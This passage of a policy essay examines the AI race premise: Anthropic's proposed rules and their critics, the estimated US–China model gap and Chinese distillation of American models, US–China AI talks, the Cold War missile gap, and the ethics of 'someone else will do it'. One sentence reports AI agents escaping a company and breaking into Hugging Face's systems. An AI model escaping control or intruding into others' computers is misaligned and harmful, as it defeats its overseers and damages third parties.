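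Sacks in effect denies the close-rival premise, at least for companies other than the two leaders. Google's autumn releases make that harder to accept than it was in September. His advice also assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI trust each other enough to stop together without a contract, and a contract would be risky under the antitrust law he doesn't want suspended. In a CBS interview quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he said of China that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead". If Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, a slowdown by both would give China much the same opening.

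Amodei answered the point about liability in November. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI law should not weaken existing liability, that companies that follow the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that liability alone is not enough. He also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, which suggests he was not trying to escape strict regulation. On the choice of auditors, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's June framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

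The charge fits some of Amodei's five principles better than others. Licensed tests and resident evaluators cost money that a rich company can spare more easily, and a challenger would have to start paying for them just as it got near the frontier. But the waiting period would probably shrink the leader's lead, because the company with the best new model could not use it in its research for two or three months, while those behind went on using their older ones.

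In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom. He insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards. He doesn't oppose regulation, but he objects to Amodei proposing it, because Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Karpf doesn't think the winner should set the pace.

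The best evidence for the sceptics is a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to people in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Trenches' description of the 37 pages that later leaked, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic official soon said the company would revise that part. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for stronger powers and for states to be free to go further.

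He may have changed his mind, or he may have written more boldly for the public than his staff did for legislators. His November essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Once they have a draft, it will be possible to see whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the wait of 60 to 90 days or try to shorten it.

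## Is there a race between the United States and China?

A law that slowed American AI developers would not bind Chinese ones. When David Sacks warns that China would "race ahead" during an American pause, he assumes that the two countries are close in capability, that both are trying to reach the same goal first, and that China would not slow down if the United States did. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the two countries could be close in capability without trying to reach the same goal.

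### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Chinese models take about seven months on average to match the ability of American ones. At the end of November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the gap at three to six months. Ahmed also reported that the best American model scored 65 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Ahmed thought the gap could widen to nine months.

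Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. For example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for about four months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their best models quickly. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason. If progress speeds up, as METR found it had at Anthropic, the gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same.

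For some purposes, though, this gap matters less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes the contest as one over access to AI. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, he says that Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of the capabilities of American ones at a lower price, and that customers can adapt most of them freely. A company choosing call-centre software may prefer such a model, but an army or a lab trying to automate AI research would care much more about the remaining 10 per cent.

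Chinese developers are chasing the best American models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. Anthropic had revealed Mythos on 7 April, so even if Tang was right, China could be almost nine months behind. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, left everyone in the American AI community "a little bit afraid". He added that the United States had been pulling further ahead in the preceding months.

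An American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. Anthropic's six-week delay could erase much of its lead over them, but it uses up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Competition with China is therefore a poor explanation for an American company rushing a launch by a few weeks.

### What Chinese companies gain by following

According to the ChinaTalk analysis, how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI depends on how much Chinese companies gain from being behind. The analysis compares them to a cyclist who is drafting, which means riding close behind the leader, out of the wind, to keep up with much less effort.

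The best-known way of drafting in AI is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records its answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Followers can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, without paying for the experiments that failed. They can buy training data and practice tasks for much less than these cost a few months earlier. Ideas also spread through published research, conversation and theft.

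The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation is worth:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
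3. Experiments such as DeepSeek's work on distilling its R1 model suggest that distillation recovers about half of this, or 6.5 months.

That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch observed. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

### Why an American slowdown might not hand China the lead

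Suppose American companies kept improving their models at the same speed but held each one private for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then learn from models six months older, and those that depended on following American models would fall from about seven months behind the best private ones to about 13. Their own computing power should keep them from falling much further behind. The Chinese models available to the public would still be about seven months behind the American ones, so the American companies might not lose many customers.

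Delaying the public release of American models by a year would be riskier. Chinese companies could stay within 13 or 14 months of the private American models on their own, so they would be only a month or two behind the public ones.

A limit on computing power would slow the American companies themselves, but by IFP's figures it would slow them less than one might expect, because each step in ability takes several times as much computing as the last. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. The table applies this rule to larger cuts and shows the lead that the American companies would eventually have.

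| American computing power compared with Chinese | Lead if China couldn't follow | Lead if following recovers 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 10 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3 months |

American companies could give up half their computing and stay ahead in every column. If they gave up three-quarters, the result would depend on whether learning from the leader closes the gap by a fixed number of months or by a share of its length. A share seems more plausible, since a company has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead, but nobody has measured the effect.

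In the extreme case, every American company would stop for a year while China carried on. Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months if they could learn all they needed from existing models, or in 13 or 14 months if they had to rely on their own work. In either case, the Americans would probably still be ahead after a six-month halt, but probably not after a two-year one.

Many proposed safety rules would take much less time than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists rules requiring developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and calls them "relatively cheap asks". These rules wouldn't use up a lead of several months, though the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei wants might use up a noticeable part of one.

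### Testing the estimate

ChinaTalk's two adjustments to the published figures don't fit together well. It puts the real gap at about nine months, two more than Epoch does, and thinks that following American companies saves China somewhat more than the 6.5 months IFP estimates. Together these imply that China would be more than 15 months behind on its own, but the difference in computing power explains only 13. Either American companies have other advantages, such as more skilled researchers, or at least one of the adjustments is too large.

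Chinese developers might also be better than American ones at getting results from limited computing power. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved through changes to its architecture and denies relying on distillation. ChinaTalk doubts that scarcity makes researchers more inventive, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect it. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and they can also copy China's best ideas. But if Moonshot is telling the truth, its progress depends less on American models than the average suggests.

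The average may hide large differences between companies. In February Anthropic reported about 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models, roughly 13 million of them from MiniMax. In September it reported nearly 200 million, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to a growing habit of accusing the whole country of what Anthropic had by then accused three labs of doing.

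The most serious difficulty concerns AI that writes software. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But customers can see what a model does when it edits files and runs tests on their own computers. A Chinese company can record those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and train on whatever works. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the American frontier in this kind of programming. AI research is mostly software work, so China may be closest in the ability that would matter most if AI began to build its successors. In that case, a slowdown that stopped only American companies from automating their research could set them back far more than the table suggests.

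Recent delays in China offer a partial test of whether Chinese companies depend on American models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November, cites people familiar with the companies. They said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that Moonshot's progress had slowed for the same reason. This is what one would expect if the companies do depend on American models, but the sources are anonymous, and a company that is late has a reason to blame somebody else. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week, GLM-5.4, and says that its new design matches models three or four times its size.

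Washington has also begun to cut off rented computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot rents most of its computing and prefers foreign suppliers. If it loses them entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Tencent said in November that its next model would also be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

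The effects will probably arrive in stages. Chan told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards against distillation affect the later stages of training, and so the smaller updates released between flagships. The loss of foreign data centres affects pretraining, and so the flagships themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that some of those others combine American chips with Huawei's. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

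### What each country says it wants

American officials describe a race. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's July 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and its introduction describes a race for global dominance.

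The plan is less dramatic than its title. Much of it concerns removing regulations, building data centres, encouraging businesses to use AI, and selling American AI to allies. A country could do all of this to lead an industry, even if it didn't expect anyone to build superintelligence.

China's best-known AI policy is also mainly about using the technology. The "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council published in August 2025, covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to be in more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The state also set up a national AI fund in 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), which is less than one of the largest American technology companies spends on data centres in a few months. A larger venture fund, which officials hope will attract a trillion yuan over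 20 years, covers several other technologies as well as AI.

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who writes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe the narrative and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which gains if politicians fear that regulation would help China. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, called in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation overstated a foreign danger.

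An American company that profits from fear of China could still be right about China, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing yet, point out that neither country has adopted the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. China's companies publish most of their models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a secret race for supremacy. Rendall and colleagues also cite the repeated loosening of American chip controls as evidence that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. That argument was reasonable when they wrote it in October, but the November rule has weakened it.

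There is a good case on the other side:

- China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower for ever.
- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the company was aiming for superintelligence.
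- The Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A country that follows another's lead may still be ambitious, as a cyclist may draft for most of a race to save energy for the final sprint. And a government with a secret programme would not announce it, just as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme.

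Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and the Chinese government wants to lead the AI industry, but there is no public sign of a state programme to reach superintelligence before the Americans. A secret programme would need enormous numbers of chips, which Chinese companies are struggling to rent.

The race premise depends more on whether there is a finish line than on whether the two countries share every goal. If superintelligence would give its first owner permanent dominance, as in Tan's winner-takes-all model, even a small chance that China is aiming for it could frighten Washington into hurrying. Without a finish line, the two countries compete over AI much as they do over cars or shipbuilding. A country that falls six months behind loses sales and some military advantage, but it can try to catch up the next year, so it has much less reason to take a catastrophic risk.

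### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI safety each time, but neither government agreed to slow down.

Around the first meeting, the two sides were discussing how to guard the most powerful models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would start from its own practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". China may be as wary of AI rules written by the leading country as it is of a three-way nuclear treaty.

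At the September meeting, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

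In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

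The channel could still help if AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An early warning might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. But the channel would not make either country's companies test their models for longer.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on overseas computing took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI launch major military action by itself. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The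 article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Until the two governments settle this, either could claim to be keeping the agreement while leaving many decisions to AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China's account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Xi asked for coordination on safety but, in the published accounts, did not offer to slow Chinese development. Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the competition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi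 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he told CNBC American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Would China slow down too?

Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown, because there hasn't been one. Anthropic's delay is too short to count and involves only one company. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese developers would slow down somewhat whatever their government wanted, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. But the Chinese government could see an American pause as a chance to catch up, and so spend more on chips and data centres.

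American pressure has so far encouraged China to become less dependent on American chips. The United States still allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the November rule.

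Restrictions on chips may increase the American lead for a few years but reduce the influence that the lead gives Washington. As long as Chinese companies rely on foreign data centres, Washington can affect how fast they train their models, and it could offer them access in return for limits on both sides. It would lose that option if Huawei's chips became good enough for Chinese companies to do without those data centres. Some of the data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the Commerce Department will decide each case separately.

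Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The business left over from Shenzhen was mainly tariffs.

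## What people conclude from the race premise, and whether believing it makes it true

Amodei and David Sacks both worry that China would overtake the United States if American companies stopped. Amodei concludes that Congress should make the companies slow down, and Sacks that it should leave them alone. The race premise can't settle their disagreement because it is only a prediction about what competitors will do. To reach a recommendation, people also have to judge what one participant can still change and which outcomes are worst.

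### Four conclusions from one premise

Anthropic's founders concluded that careful people should be among those who build AI, because if several companies will build it anyway, a careful one could reduce the danger from all of them. In his November essay Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". He says it means competing with other companies for staff and customers in a way that makes those companies more careful, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

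If Amodei is right, the payoff premise is partly false, because a company that neglects safety loses engineers. The effect should be strongest for practices that recruits can see and care about. The evidence for how strong it is comes from Amodei's own account.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. His strategy therefore works only if the first effect outweighs the second. Suppose Anthropic's example cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, but the faster pace leaves less time for research and raises the risk back to 10. Anthropic would then have left the risk unchanged and made any catastrophe come sooner.

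On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". If so, other companies would match an insufficient standard of safety and reach superintelligence sooner. He adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the effect is weaker. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is probably sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei could answer that Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos.

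Others conclude that their own country has to win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. If neither country will stop, he wants the United States to get there first. His argument works only if the winner can control what it builds, and if losing to China would be worse than the extra danger from hurrying. Andreessen made the argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, so it also depends on regulation delaying the United States by more time than it can spare. Many of the rules now under discussion would cause much shorter delays.

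*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from assumptions that might persuade a government to race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first, so a race makes war between great powers more likely. The paper argues that a race would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. A government that puts survival first should therefore prefer an agreement over racing.

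People who draw this conclusion have to reject the no-coordination premise, and they need each government to believe the danger is real. A president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will see much less reason to sign.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that applied to everyone. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. If the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause, Anthropic would continue even without a race, and competition explains less of the company's behaviour than its statements suggest.

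Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, conclude that resisting full automation is pointless because somebody will bring it about. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded the non-profit Epoch AI, and Fortune reported that the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor when he announced Mechanize. But if resistance is pointless, it follows only that people needn't resist. Barnett and colleagues justify helping to bring automation about with a separate belief, that full automation is good and the sooner it comes the better. Someone who expected it to be terrible could accept their whole prediction and still work to delay it or prepare for it.

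### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a few talented researchers, and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

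Talk of a race makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide the outcome of a stag hunt, where each side does best by matching the other. Suppose two developers, A and B, will each be careful only if they think the other is at least two-thirds likely to be careful, and both put the chance at 80 per cent. A year of speeches about a ruthless race then lowers A's estimate to 60 per cent, so A cuts its testing, although B is still being careful. B notices and cuts its own testing, which A takes as evidence that the speeches were right.

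Talk of a race can also make cooperation easier. *Pacing the Frontier* described intense competition, but it also let every company know that people working for its rivals wanted a way to slow down. That is reassuring in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do.

Talk of a race can also affect politics directly. In a collection of essays from the University of Cambridge, the Bennett School (2026) warns that whether the idea of a race is accurate matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices politicians consider. For example, a minister who is sure that China will cheat may never ask what an agreement with China would look like, so nobody finds out whether China would have signed.

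### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" is a well-known case of a mistaken belief about a rival's progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA projected late that year that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the Air Force projected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two at the end of 1960, and it never had more than the United States during this period.

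People compared early estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department did not begin to estimate how many the Soviet Union would probably build until January 1960. High figures suited the Air Force because they justified more American missiles and bombers, and they suited Democrats who wanted to call President Eisenhower weak.

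The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer, Tim Naftali said the Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared the Americans would take advantage. Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. Records of leadership meetings from that period show the leaders discussing how many floors to put on apartment buildings whose balconies were collapsing.

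John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and voters who believed in it were mistaken. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, says in an interview published by the National Security Archive that Kennedy sincerely believed a leaked Air Force estimate, and that it took McNamara about three weeks in office to learn the estimate was wrong. But Day's *Of myths and missiles* calls it a myth that Kennedy was kept in the dark until he became president.

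By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that there was no missile gap, but the United States kept building. In December 1962 McNamara told Kennedy privately that they should work out how many strategic weapons they needed and then "double it and buy it", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines. That month, in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case".

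The false belief was only one cause of this build-up. Eisenhower had already started the Minuteman and Polaris programmes, and McNamara later gave a reason that didn't depend on a gap. According to Weapons and Warfare's summary of the same 1967 speech, he said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and Washington didn't know whether it would. Belief in the missile gap made a larger force popular and a smaller one politically dangerous, and the force kept growing after officials knew the gap didn't exist.

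The Soviet Union then built the missile force Americans had feared in 1957. Its intercontinental missile launchers rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967, and it later overtook the United States. McNamara blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's preparations trigger the other's. If he was right, the Americans helped to create the threat they had imagined, and Khrushchev's bluff left his country facing a much bigger arsenal. But Harold Brown, a later defence secretary quoted by Arms Control Wonk, observed that the Soviet Union kept adding to its forces even when the United States slowed down, which suggests that American restraint would not have helped much.

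### Denying a real race

*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) argued against the idea that the United States was mostly racing against itself. Wohlstetter compared 51 official predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union deployed. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and for intercontinental missiles it averaged two-thirds of the true number. Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap, an earlier overestimate, had pushed officials to underestimate, and that many commentators kept accusing the Pentagon of exaggeration regardless of the figures.

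His test begins after the missile gap had proved false, so it doesn't excuse that earlier mistake. It does show that people can also keep believing there is no real race despite years of contrary evidence. He also disputed that exaggerating a threat must lead to a spiral. McNamara had argued against a large missile defence system because the Soviet Union could build enough missiles to overwhelm it. People can give up when a threat seems big enough, much as some people stop resisting AI because they believe it is unstoppable.

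Naftali pointed out that Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin while he was bluffing, and that no president could safely tell the public to ignore him without good intelligence. Governments face the same difficulty with AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right that mostly American voices created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, but a government that relied on that argument and was wrong could be badly unprepared. Competition among American companies is obviously real, and denying it would weaken the case for a law that binds them all.

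Photographs settled the argument about Soviet missiles when speeches could not. Governments that want to avoid both mistakes about AI would need something comparable, such as a way to see how many chips a rival is using and what for.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The claim that "no company will hold back" can be a prediction or an excuse. When a historian makes it, we can check it against what the companies do. When a chief executive makes it, the claim includes her own company, so she could make it false by holding back. Her competitors' behaviour may explain why she doesn't, but she still has to justify her decision.

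The usual justification is that somebody else would do the same thing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, which Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021) summarise. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because another scientist would take it if he refused. Glover judges actions only by their consequences, so he accepts that an action that makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people often overlook the difference they make.

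Suppose a company is about to release a model that would do 100 units of harm over the two years people would use it. If the company holds the model back, there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival releases an equally harmful one three months later, which people would use for the remaining 21 months. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 100 × 21/24 = 70 units, so holding the model back would prevent 30. "Someone else will" is a fairly accurate prediction here, but even on Glover's strict view the company would be responsible for those 30 units if it released the model. The prediction would excuse the company completely only if the replacement were certain, immediate and equally harmful.

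If the rival's model would do twice as much harm, refusing leads to 140 units of expected harm and releasing leads to 100. That is the best argument for a careful company to stay in the race, and Amodei's strategy depends on something like it. But it justifies releasing a model only if it is safer than the rival's, so a company that drops its safeguards to the rival's level can't use it.

The replacement must also act independently. If companies A and B each release a model because they expect the other to, each can truthfully say that the other would have gone ahead, but neither would have done so if both had expected restraint. Glover describes related cases as spirals, in which one small action influences others. For example, a party that loses votes looks hopeless and then loses more, so a vote for a losing party can matter even if it seems useless.

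Harm can also seem to disappear when many people each cause a small part of it. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where each of 100 people has a lunch of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but everyone goes hungry. Glover says each bandit is responsible for 100 beans, a whole lunch. Likewise, an engineer who makes a small contribution to a dangerous system can't treat her share of the harm as zero.

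Some philosophers think "someone else will do it anyway" doesn't justify an act even when it's true. Bernard Williams imagined a captain offering a man called Jim a choice between shooting one villager and watching the captain's men shoot all twenty. Even if Jim should shoot, Williams thought, it matters that Jim would be the one who killed the villager. On this view, a company is responsible for what its own model does, whatever its rivals would have released. Others argue from fairness that people should do their part even when it won't change the outcome.

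Glover saw a danger in his own position, that people who believed harmless-looking participation was acceptable would invent bad arguments that their own participation made no difference. Companies are especially likely to do this, because the people who estimate how quickly and carelessly a rival would replace them have a financial stake in the answer.

One way to test a company's claim that competition forces it to take risks is to ask whether it would support a rule that also bound its rivals. A company that releases a risky model only because others would do so should welcome such a rule, as the Staffordshire potters did. If it opposes every such rule and can't explain why the rules would fail, competition is probably not what is stopping it from being careful.
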